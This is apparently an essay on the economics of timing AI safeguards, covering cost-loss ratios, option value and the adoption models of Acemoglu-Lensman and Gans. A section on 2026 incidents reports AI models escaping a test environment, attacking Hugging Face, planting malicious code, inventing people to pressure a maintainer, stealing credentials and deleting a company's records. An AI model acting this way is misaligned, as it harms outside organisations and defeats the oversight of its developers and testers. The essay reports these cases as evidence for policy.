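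The simulation also stops on 1 June. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* points out that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the autumn measures also came earlier. UnHerd (2025) cites a review of many studies that found lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3% on average. That average gives reason to doubt the largest estimates, but it does not measure the effect of locking down one week earlier while infections are growing rapidly.

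Acting a week earlier matters less when the danger is not growing. In *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a model of the epidemic on the island of Ireland, moving the second lockdown forward by a week had no clear effect on hospital admissions. People had been reducing their contacts before the lockdown began. Planners should therefore expect the harm from delay to multiply for AI dangers that spread by themselves, such as an engineered virus or self-copying malware. But the harm from AI fraud may grow only as fast as the number of people using AI to commit it.

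### AI incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in the attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the immediate consequences as limited, but adds that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI reports that its agents had begun communicating in unexpected ways in May and had caused an outage in an internal system in early July. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. OpenAI had several weeks to act on the first signs, but a plan to watch for danger and then react works only if somebody recognises those signs.

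AISI had a similar incident the same month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, giving them open internet access and switching off their developers' filters to measure their full abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Claude Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

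AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so using them here would probably have had few drawbacks, and even a small chance of such behaviour would have justified it. The share of runs that went wrong is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the filters were off and an error in the instructions made some tasks look impossible to solve by permitted means.

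Anthropic's own tests affected outside organisations. Anthropic identified four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises, because a set-up mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted records. Anthropic later found that the filters on its public Claude Fable 5 model, which it had not applied to testing, would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth.

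One of these incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. In the earlier example, a similar delay of eight months made watching and reacting far worse than starting early.

The damage in all these cases was small compared with the disasters planners worry about, but near misses help them estimate how likely a large loss is. If human reviewers stop 90% of attempts like the one AISI found, a single attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%.

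### Putting a figure on *H*

For a rare disaster, *H* is the yearly probability of the disaster multiplied by the loss and divided by 12. If an unprotected model would create a 5% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss, the expected harm is $50 billion a year, or about $4.2 billion a month. A safeguard that costs $50 million a month and removes the whole risk then has a cost-loss ratio of 1.2%, so it should be in force once the chance that the crossing has happened reaches 1.2%.

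*H* should be the probability of disaster given that the crossing has already happened. Suppose a forecaster sees a 1% chance of disaster next year and a 20% chance that models already have the dangerous capability. If the disaster can happen only with that capability, *H* is 1% divided by 20%, or 5%. Using 1% would count the uncertainty about the crossing twice, because the cost-loss rule already accounts for it through *F*. *H* should also exclude any risk that would exist without AI.

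The next table gives the start date for the $50 million safeguard, with its cost-loss ratio in brackets. It uses the forecast with a median of 24 months and a log-spread of 0.5.

| Yearly chance after the crossing | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | never (600%) | month 27.2 (60%) | month 11.0 (6%) |
| 1% | month 27.2 (60%) | month 11.0 (6%) | month 6.8 (0.6%) |
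| 5% | month 13.3 (12%) | month 7.8 (1.2%) | month 5.3 (0.12%) |

If the yearly chance of the loss is 5%, people whose estimates of its size differ by a factor of 100 choose dates for the safeguard only eight months apart. If the chance is 0.1%, they may disagree about whether the safeguard is worth having at all. More research on the size of the loss is therefore most useful when the cost-loss ratio might be high.

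The loss in this calculation is an average, so it has to include unlikely extremes. It also has to include deaths, valued in money. The biosecurity experts' forecasts imply 100 extra deaths a month. At $10 million a life, those deaths would add $1 billion to *H*, which alone would justify the $50 million safeguard at a 5% chance of a crossing.

### Why developers may choose a later date

Developers decide when many safeguards start, but they do not bear the same costs as society. Suppose a developer bears the whole cost of a restriction but only 5% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. In the example with a 5% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss, the developer's cost-loss ratio is 24%, compared with 1.2% for society. Its best start date is month 16.9, nine months later than society's. If users bear four fifths of the restriction cost, the developer's ratio falls to 4.8% and its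 best start date moves up to month 10.4.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, derive a similar condition for a single company deciding when to release a model that might be unsafe. The company's incentives match society's if its liability is the same share of the total harm as its profit is of the total benefit. The total harm is the company's liability plus the harm to others, and the total benefit is its profit plus the benefit to consumers. For example, a company that keeps a quarter of the benefit should pay for a quarter of the harm. If it pays less, it has a reason to release too soon, and if it pays more, it has a reason to release too late.

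Competition can push companies to release AI systems too early even when liability is set correctly. Choi and colleagues model two companies that can each release a system now or test it first. The first to release wins a larger share of the market, so both may release early even though they would earn more if both tested first. This is more likely when releasing first brings a larger gain, and when the companies' systems are similar.

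Competition can also delay release. If testing reveals little and the models carry much the same risks, each company may wait to learn from its rival's release. Release then comes later than would maximise the companies' combined profit. That delay can benefit society. Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would be very large, it is best for society if neither company releases early, unless later payoffs are weighted heavily.

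Their model assumes that a company can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. This is plausible for an AI system that runs on the company's own computers, but it fails for one whose weights have been published. Releasing weights prematurely therefore does more harm than their model accounts for.

Fear of rivals can delay safeguards even when a disaster would ruin the companies themselves. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce one. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites this exchange and models the problem with two companies. In the model, the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits rises as the leading company advances.

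A company in this model keeps going as long as the percentage gain in profit from advancing exceeds the chance of disaster. Suppose moving a month ahead of a rival that has stopped would raise profits by 3%. The company will then accept a monthly risk of up to 3%. A monopolist that would gain only 1% would stop when the risk reached 1%. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when companies can see each other stop immediately, the leader stops somewhere between these two levels of risk. It is willing to stop at the higher one because its rival will see this and stop too.

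Slow or unreliable information weakens this restraint. If companies take too long to find out that a rival has stopped, both may race on until disaster is certain. They always do so if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Faster detection generally limits how far they go, but at moderate levels of trust it can make them go further, because each company is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

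Both stopping points depend only on the companies' profits. If a disaster would also kill people outside the industry, even a monopolist might stop later than is best for society, unless the public gained enough from better models to outweigh the added risk.

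## When waiting for more evidence is worth its price

Most of the calculations so far assume that a planner learns nothing between making a forecast and imposing a safeguard. In practice, researchers run new tests, people find new uses for models, and forecasters revise their numbers. A government that waits can use this evidence and may avoid imposing a rule against a danger that doesn't exist, but if the danger is real, people can be harmed in the meantime.

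### Option value

Economists first studied this trade-off in decisions about wild land. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry in another paper, analyzed the choice between preserving land and developing it. A country that preserves a forest can still clear it later, but it cannot bring back a forest it has cleared. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives an example in which preserving a forest for good brings a benefit of 320 if the forest proves valuable, perhaps because it contains useful genetic material, and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping the forest for now and clearing it for farming later brings 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, promising today to preserve the forest forever brings 190 on average, while waiting to find out and preserving it only if it proves valuable brings 230.

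The extra 40 is the option value of waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. For two choices with uncertain values *A* and *B*,

option value = E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*]),

where E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. The left-hand term is the average result for someone who learns the outcome and then takes the better choice. The right-hand term is the result for someone who has to choose now. The difference is never negative, because a person who receives information can always ignore it. It also doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

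Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose a factory costs $800,000 and earns $100,000 this year. From next year it will earn either $150,000 or $50,000 a year forever, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building it now gives an expected profit of $300,000. Waiting a year and building only if earnings turn out to be high raises the expected profit to $386,000. A company that asks only whether the factory would be profitable will build it too soon.

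Fisher proved that the environmental and business theories are mathematically the same. An option to postpone is valuable only if people learn something by waiting, and what they learn is valuable only if they can still change course. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anybody develops the land. Technologies that people learn about mainly by using them need a different model.

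*The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) treats a law as an investment. Lawmakers cannot recover what they spend making a law that fails, they don't know in advance how well it will work, and they can usually pass it later. A law can therefore be worth postponing even when its benefits exceed its costs, although society goes without those benefits in the meantime. The paper also considers laws that give lawmakers new information as soon as they take effect, which is a reason to pass them earlier.

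### A rule that nobody can undo

A small example shows how much evidence is worth. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion that cannot be recovered, and there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. If it is, it will do *w* billion dollars of harm during the next few years and $100 billion after that, unless the rule is in force. The government can impose the rule now, never impose it, or wait a few years for evidence that settles whether the danger is real.

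| Choice | Cost if the danger is real (20%) | Cost if it is not (80%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impose the rule now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Never impose it | *w* + 100 | 0 | 0.2*w* + 20 |
| Wait for perfect evidence | *w* + 10 | 0 | 0.2*w* + 2 |

Imposing the rule now is clearly better than never imposing it. But waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × (*w* + 10), where *w* is the harm the danger would do during the wait. That is less than the cost of acting now, which is 10, if *w* is below 40. If *w* is 15, for example, waiting has an expected cost of 5, half the cost of acting now. If *w* is 60, waiting has an expected cost of 14, so acting now is better.

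The expected value of perfect information is how much the government's expected cost would fall if it could learn today, for free, whether the danger is real. Without information, the best decision has an expected cost of 10. With it, the government would impose the rule only in the 20% of cases where the danger is real, at an expected cost of 2. Perfect information is therefore worth 8, and the government should not accept a higher expected cost than that to get evidence of any kind. The expected cost of waiting is 0.2*w*, which reaches 8 when *w* is 40. Hanemann's later paper, *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that option value in the Arrow-Fisher-Henry sense cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole.

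Information is worth most when the decision is close. If *w* is zero, perfect information is worth 0.9 when the chance of danger is 1%, 9 when it is 10%, 5 when it is 50% and 1 when it is 90%. The peak is at 10%, the rule's cost-loss ratio, where a government without more evidence could defend either choice. Research that would greatly help that government may be of little use to one that is already 90% sure of the danger.

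The most a government can save by waiting for evidence is the cost of the rule, so a larger disaster does not necessarily make evidence more valuable. If the later harm were 10,000 instead of 100, perfect information would still be worth only 8, because the government could still avoid the whole loss by paying 10 today. This helps explain why option value matters a great deal for a moratorium on AI development and very little for an inexpensive filter.

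### When evidence is late, weak or missing

**Evidence that cannot change the decision.** Suppose the evidence never gives a false positive but reveals a real danger only half the time. If the government imposes the rule only after a positive result, it has a 10% chance of imposing the rule, at a cost of 10, and a 10% chance of missing the danger, which leads to the later harm of 100. The expected cost of waiting is then 0.2*w* + 11, compared with 10 for acting now, so acting now is better whatever *w* is.

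A more careful government would notice that a negative result still leaves an 11% chance of danger (0.1 divided by 0.9), which is above the cost-loss ratio of 10%, so it would impose the rule anyway. Its costs would then be 0.2*w* + 10, and it would gain nothing from waiting because no result could change its decision. In this example, a test has value only if it catches more than five ninths of real dangers, or about 56%.

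Perfect evidence might also have only a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the wait. If it doesn't arrive, the chance of danger is still 20%, which is enough to justify the rule. If the government then imposes the rule, the expected cost is 0.2*w* + 6, so waiting is better than acting at the start if *w* is below 20. But if it keeps waiting until the later harm arrives, the expected cost rises to 0.2*w* + 11, and acting at the start would have been better. A plan to wait therefore needs a date on which the government will impose the rule even if no evidence has arrived.

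**Evidence can come too late to use.** By the time the government has the evidence, developers may have published dangerous model weights, or the legislature may need another two years to pass a law. If the rule can then prevent only 80% of the later harm, waiting costs 0.2*w* + 6. If it can prevent only 60%, waiting costs 0.2*w* + 10, and waiting isn't worthwhile even for perfect evidence.

| Evidence after the wait | Waiting is better if *w* is below |
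|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 |
| Catches 90% of real dangers | 31 |
| Catches 80% of real dangers | 22 |
| Catches 50% of real dangers | never better |
| Perfect, but has only a 50% chance of arriving (government then acts anyway) | 20 |
| Perfect, but the rule can then prevent only 80% of the later harm | 20 |
| Perfect, but the rule can then prevent only 60% of the later harm | never better |

These problems also add up. Suppose a test catches 80% of real dangers and the rule can then prevent only 80% of the later harm. The loss from waiting is then 0.2*w* + 8.8, so waiting is better only if *w* is below 6. The case for waiting weakens quickly when the evidence is merely good, rather than the near-perfect evidence that people who favour waiting often have in mind.

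### Lasting rules and lasting harm

The example assumes that the rule is irreversible. Some AI rules are easier to withdraw than others, and governments have much less reason to wait before imposing those. Suppose the government could recover 90% of the rule's cost if the danger turned out not to exist. Acting now would then have an expected cost of 2.8 instead of 10, and waiting for perfect evidence would be better only if *w* were below 4.

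Harm can also be permanent, which favours acting early. Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) models both kinds of irreversibility together. In its example, a policy with an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion would end pollution of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the pollution disappears each year. In ten years, the damage will change permanently to either $10 or $30 a ton, with equal probability. At 4% interest, the policy's expected benefits exceed its cost by $500 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit test favours acting now. But waiting ten years, and acting only if the damage rises to $30, is slightly better. Small changes to the assumptions reverse this result.

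| Assumptions | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| As above | Wait | $87 million |
| Only 1% of the pollution disappears each year | Act now | $162 million |
| The government can recover 90% of the policy's cost | Act now | $98 million |
| The damage will change to $0 or $40 a ton | Wait | $506 million |

In the last row, a worse possible outcome makes waiting more attractive, which Pindyck explains with a "good news principle". If the damage turns out to be high, the government will want the policy whether or not it waited. It regrets having acted early only if the damage turns out to be low, and its regret grows as the damage gets lower. But the last row keeps the average damage the same as before. Adding a worse catastrophe to a forecast without adding a better outcome also raises the average, which strengthens the case for acting now.

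Being able to recover some of a policy's cost strengthens the case for acting early only if the recoverable share is large enough. In the model, a government that could recover less than 62.5% of the cost would keep the policy even after good news, because letting the pollution resume would do more damage than the recovered money was worth. Acting now is the better choice once the government can recover about 75%. By the same reasoning, a sunset clause does little to justify an early AI rule if companies have already spent most of the money by the time the rule expires.

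Economic theory alone cannot determine which kind of irreversibility matters more. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) reviews attempts to answer the question for climate change. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, and the equipment that companies buy to reduce them is also long-lasting. Several studies that leave out catastrophes find that the cost of the equipment matters more, and that governments should therefore move slowly. One reason is that warming is gradual enough for later emissions cuts to make up for a slow start.

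Studies that include catastrophes can reach the opposite conclusion, but only if more pollution makes a catastrophe much more likely. In one model, the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year whatever people do, so the best response is to pollute more now. In another, a catastrophe happens once pollution passes an unknown level, and the best policy is very cautious. Pindyck complained that these studies mostly assumed their catastrophes instead of inferring them from data, and judged that the research had not settled whether to act quickly or slowly.

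For AI, too, it matters how much danger another year of waiting adds. It may add little where companies can still withdraw their models, but a great deal where developers keep publishing dangerous weights. A government could therefore have good reason to postpone rules for models that companies can withdraw while acting now on those with published weights.

The prospect of learning can also affect how cautious people should be now, even if nothing is irreversible. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study people who consume something that may do damage later and who expect science to reveal how much. These people have a reason to consume more today, because better knowledge will help them adapt, but also a reason to hold back, because the news could be bad. The paper proves that expected scientific progress justifies more prevention now only if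 people's prudence is greater than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much they dislike a gamble, and prudence how strongly they save when their future becomes less certain.

In economists' most common formula, a person with consumption *x* has risk aversion of *γ*/*x* and prudence of (*γ* + 1)/*x*, where *γ* is a constant. Prudence is more than twice risk aversion only if *γ* is below 1. With a value above 1, as economists often assume, the prospect of better science is a reason for less caution today. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich list this prospect, irreversibility and people's dislike of unknown probabilities as possible grounds for precaution. In a related chapter, they conclude that the popular advice to keep more options open when uncertainty grows has only a weak basis in economics, because other effects can outweigh it.

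### The case for waiting on AI bills

Will Rinehart applies option value to AI legislation in *The Value of Waiting* (2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. Rinehart argues that regulators can use their authority now or save it for later, and that a fair assessment of a new rule has to count the flexibility they would lose. When a new technology outpaces the law, he argues, the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise. He adds that AI is already subject to more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents, as well as consumer protection law and product recalls.

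Existing law strengthens the case for waiting because it reduces the harm people suffer in the meantime. If it cut *w* from 50 to 25 in the two-period example, waiting for perfect evidence would become better than acting now. But Rinehart does not estimate the harm during the wait, or say when the evidence will arrive or how reliable it will be. The article makes a good case that waiting has some value, but does not show whether that value exceeds the harm.

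Rinehart also acknowledges a cost of waiting that the example leaves out. Companies that don't know what rules are coming face legal risk, and some would accept a federal law to reduce it. They face this risk whether or not the danger is real. If this cost were 3 in the example, waiting for perfect evidence would be better only if *w* were below 25, rather than below 40. Rinehart responds that badly designed state laws could leave companies worse off than the uncertainty does.

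Rinehart holds that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. That may be right for a danger that grows slowly and gives clear signs. It applies poorly to a model that escapes human control as soon as it can, because detecting the escape may not help anyone reverse it.

### Preparing to act later

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, use the same idea to argue that governments should start preparing now. Like Rinehart, they want to avoid strict rules for now, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers soon made largely obsolete. But they also think AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, and that governments will need years to hire experts, set up secure testing and write flexible laws. A government that begins only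 when the danger is obvious may miss the best time to act.

The two-period example supports this argument. Suppose an unprepared government would respond so slowly, even to perfect evidence, that it could prevent only half of the later harm. Waiting would cost 0.2*w* + 12, so the government would do better to impose the rule today. If it spent 1 on preparation and could then prevent 90% of the later harm, waiting would cost 0.2*w* + 5, including the preparation, and would be better if *w* was below 25. People who want to postpone AI rules therefore have their own reason to support a capable regulator.

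Most of the measures that Winter and Bullock recommend cost taxpayers more than they cost companies. They include government testing of models, better pay for technical staff, protection for whistleblowers, standards for securing model weights, and a requirement that companies tell the government about risks. The Biden administration proposed such a reporting rule, but the government dropped it after President Trump took office. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

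They also recommend rules that agencies can update. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) shows theoretically that the more precise a rule is, the more lawmakers gain by waiting, so a less precise rule can be an alternative to delay. But a vague rule is harder for companies to follow and gives more power to an agency.

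Laws that prevent regulation can also remove options. In 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. An earlier version of the ban would have lasted ten years. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so a ban would have been hard to reverse and Congress might have put nothing in its place. They advise Congress to choose a federal approach before overriding state laws. Rinehart's reasoning about keeping authority in reserve seems to support the same conclusion, though Rinehart is wary of how states might use that authority.

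Winter and Bullock go too far when they argue that keeping options open justifies almost any amount of public spending and political effort. They reason that the stakes are so high that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would be worth many times its cost. But if a known rule costing 10 would prevent the whole disaster, preparation can save at most 10, however large the disaster is.

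Their claim is much stronger if nobody yet knows which rule would work. Suppose a rule imposed today has only a 50% chance of being the right one, and nobody can replace it later. If the later harm is 100, acting now has an expected cost of 20, and perfect information about the danger and the right rule is worth 18. If the later harm is 10,000, that information is worth 1,008. In this case, the value of preparation grows with the size of the disaster, though it still has a limit.

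A common objection is that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. If preparation created a 25% chance that the government would impose the rule when there was no danger, this would add 2 to the expected cost of waiting. Waiting would then be better only if *w* were below 15, instead of 25. Winter and Bullock respond that elected officials should supervise the regulators, and that testing and reporting are hard to abuse. They left broader emergency powers out of their proposals because they worry about abuse, citing the American government's dispute with Anthropic over a military contract.

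### Rules that produce evidence

Demanding more evidence before regulating can also keep that evidence from appearing. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) respond to politicians, investors and researchers who want strong evidence of harm before governments adopt demanding AI rules. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and his co-authors accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they draw the opposite conclusion about process rules, because those rules help produce the missing evidence.

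Evidence may not appear on its own, for several reasons. Companies choose what to publish. Microsoft never released a public report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since opponents could use the documents in court. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. A shuttle with a 10% chance of disaster on every launch would complete nine launches safely 39% of the time.

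Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures, including registration of the most capable models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. When they compared six countries and the EU in February 2025, none had adopted all 15, and the EU had adopted the most. California and New York have since passed laws that require frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk.

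In the two-period example, a process rule can make it sensible to postpone a substantive one. If a test catches only half of real dangers, the government has no reason to wait. If a reporting rule costs 1 and raises that share to 90%, waiting costs 0.2*w* + 4.8 in total and is better than acting now when *w* is below 26. Rinehart's preference for detection is consistent with this, although he does not propose new reporting duties.

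Casper and colleagues are also suspicious of the motives behind some calls for evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used similar language to delay regulation, and a prominent article on evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had ties to companies that they did not disclose there. This is a reason to examine such calls closely, but it doesn't make them wrong. Vested interests can exploit uncertainty to argue for or against regulation, and Gollier and Treich warn that governments can misuse precaution for protectionism. A fairer way to judge a call for delay is to ask its supporters what result would change their minds and when they expect to have it.

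The argument for process rules depends on keeping them inexpensive. Casper and his co-authors call the risk of unnecessary paperwork from registering models practically negligible, and Winter and Bullock describe reporting in similar terms. But the EU's requirement of a quality-management system for high-risk AI is also a process rule, and setting up such a system can cost a company €330,000. If the reporting rule in the example cost 5 instead of 1, waiting would be better than acting now only if *w* were below 6.

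## Learning from wider use versus learning from time

In the two-period example, the government gets its evidence by waiting. That works if researchers can study a danger while few people use the technology. But some effects of AI appear only once many people use it, and a government that limits its use may know no more in two years than it does today. Economists have modelled both cases, and their advice for one is nearly the opposite of their advice for the other. Their models concern how fast people should adopt AI, so the restriction in this section is a limit on use, which the government relaxes as the evidence improves.

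### When evidence comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as AI. Output from the new technology grows faster, but there may be a disaster, after which every industry using the new technology suffers damage every year. The damage grows with the technology's capability, and some industries will be unable to switch back to the old one.

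Nobody knows whether the disaster will come. Let *μ* be the probability that it will, given that it hasn't happened yet. If it is coming, it arrives at a rate of *λ* a year. Each quiet year makes it less likely that there will ever be a disaster, so the probability changes at the rate

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

In the paper's numerical example, *μ* starts at 20% and *λ* is 5% a year. *μ* falls to 8% after 20 quiet years and to 3% after 40. The case for delay depends on the assumption that *μ* falls at this rate whether or not anyone uses the technology.

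Suppose an industry produces *O* a year with the old technology and *N* with the new one, and that a disaster would do damage of *k* × *N* a year. Let *η* be the chance that the industry cannot switch back, *ρ* the rate at which society discounts the future, and *g*old and *g*new the growth rates of the two technologies. The industry should adopt the new technology when

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*old) + (*k* − 1) × *N*/(*ρ* − *g*new)].

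The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, *μλη* is the yearly rate at which a disaster strikes and traps the industry, and the bracket is the loss from being trapped. That loss is the old output the industry can no longer return to, plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

In the example, *ρ* is 4%, *g*old is 2%, *η* is one half, and *k* runs from 1 in the safest industry to 5 in the most dangerous. If *g*new is 2.6%, the new technology produces 13% more than the old one by year 20. The yearly risk of being trapped is then 0.21%. If trapped, the safest industry would lose 50 times its current yearly output under the old technology, and the most dangerous would lose 372 times. The expected losses are 11% and 78% of a year's output, so the safest industry should switch and the most dangerous one should wait.

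As *μ* falls, switching becomes worthwhile for industries where the technology is more dangerous, so the best path is gradual, and adoption along it typically starts slowly and then speeds up. The damage an industry can tolerate rises roughly in proportion to 1/*μ*, and late in the example *μ* halves about every 14 years. If industries differ in how useful the technology is to them, and not in how dangerous it is, learning makes it best to adopt quickly at first and more slowly later.

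| Year | Probability of a disaster | Industries that should have switched, growth of 2.6% | Growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | none | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | all | 58% |

Faster growth brings the first switch forward, from year 18 to year 9, because the new technology gains a useful lead over the old one sooner. From about year 22, however, adoption should be slower when growth is faster, for two reasons. First, the damage grows along with the technology. Over the long run, an industry that cannot switch back loses 71 times its current yearly net damage at 2.6% growth and 500 times at 3.8%. Second, a ten-year delay gives up 13% of the discounted value of the new technology's output at 2.6% growth, but only 2% at 3.8%. If the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the technology's output, adoption should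 instead be faster when growth is faster.

The advice to slow adoption when a technology promises faster growth should carry little weight with most governments. When growth is 3.8% and the discount rate is 4%, half of the technology's discounted output comes more than 340 years from now. Delay appears to sacrifice little only because the distant future counts for so much. A government that mainly cares about the next few decades would lose a large share of the benefits it values if it delayed by ten years.

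The assumption that evidence about a technology's risks builds up even when nobody uses it is also hard to accept in full. In the slower-growth example, nobody should use the new technology for 18 years, yet the probability of a disaster falls from 20% to 9% over that time. Acemoglu and Lensman reply that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it spreads widely. If the probability stayed at 20% until somebody used the technology, the safest industry would wait until year 37, unless the government let it start sooner to learn about the risk.

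Another difficulty is that *λ* sets both how soon a disaster would come and how fast society learns. The model therefore can't account for researchers discovering a danger long before it causes a disaster. The paper warns that its conclusions depend on its assumptions and that estimates of the key numbers are extremely uncertain.

The model gives stronger support for treating industries differently. Companies switch too soon if they bear only part of the damage. In one version of the example, a company bears the square root of the damage multiple, so if the damage is four times output, it bears only two times output. With growth of 2.6%, 92% of industries would have switched by year 30, although only 29% should have. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a government can always improve on this by letting the safer industries choose freely and banning the technology in the most dangerous ones until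 a set date.

### When evidence comes from use

The economist Joshua Gans makes the opposite assumption, that nobody discovers the harm unless people use the technology. His model in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), which responds to proposals to delay AI, has two periods. Full use brings a benefit of *b* in each period and, if the technology is harmful, does damage of *d*, which is larger than *b*. The prior probability of harm is *μ*. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding this out by the end of the first period equals the share of people who use it, so full use reveals whether it is harmful.

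A government that couldn't learn would allow the technology only if *b* exceeded *μd*. With *b* = 1 and *d* = 4, it would allow it up to a 25% chance of harm. A government that can learn, and can withdraw the technology afterwards, also counts the second period. There it keeps the benefit if the technology proves safe and loses nothing if it proves harmful. With a discount factor of *δ*, full adoption is right as long as

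*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0,

which holds up to

*μ* = (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*).

Gans's January 2024 preprint has a minus sign in this denominator, but solving the inequality gives a plus. With *δ* = 0.9, the limit is 39%. At a 30% chance of harm, for example, the expected loss of 0.2 in the first period is smaller than the expected gain of 0.63 in the second. A government should therefore allow the technology in order to find out whether it is harmful, even if it would reject it on its immediate merits.

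If people cannot stop using the technology, everyone who adopts it in the first period is stuck with it in the second, even if it proves harmful. Full adoption is then best only if the chance of harm is at most 15%. Between 15% and 29%, partial adoption is best, because it reveals something about whether the technology is harmful while limiting how many people are stuck with it. Above 29%, the government should keep the technology out altogether. The preprint's formula gives 33% as that upper limit, but between 29% and 33% even the best level of partial adoption does worse than no adoption.

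Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover the harm without any public use. The table shows the best level of first-period use in each case, using the same numbers and assuming the laboratory is certain to find any harm by the second period.

| Chance of harm | Evidence from use, use can stop | Evidence from use, use cannot stop | Evidence from a laboratory, use can stop | Evidence from a laboratory, use cannot stop |
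|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | full | full | full | full |
| 20% | full | 69% | full | none |
| 27% | full | 45% | none | none |
| 35% | full | none | none | none |
| 45% | none | none | none | none |

If a technology has a 35% chance of causing harm and the government can withdraw it later, the government should allow full use if the evidence comes from use, but no use yet if it comes from laboratory research. Two officials who agree on the benefit, the damage and the chance of harm can therefore completely disagree about delay because they expect the evidence to come from different sources. When the technology can be withdrawn and the chance of harm is below 25%, laboratory research gives no reason to hold it back, because the government can act on the results whenever they arrive. Like option value, laboratory research becomes a reason to wait only when the choice is hard to reverse.

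How long harm takes to appear matters as much as how likely it is. Suppose the trial period lasts one month, and a technology that proves safe brings benefits for another 119 months. Ignoring discounting, the acceptable chance of harm rises from 39% to 98%, because one month of harm is small compared with nearly ten years of benefits. If the harm instead takes ten years to appear, a month of full use reveals nothing about it, and the argument for moving quickly no longer holds.

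Gans's model is least convincing about how evidence of harm grows with use. If the chance of discovering harm rises in direct proportion to the number of users, the best policy for a reversible technology is always to allow full use or none. But the first 10,000 users of a chatbot probably reveal far more about its harms than the next 10,000. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. That advice makes more sense if small groups of users reveal a lot about harm, or if wide adoption is hard to undo.

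### Small trials and liability

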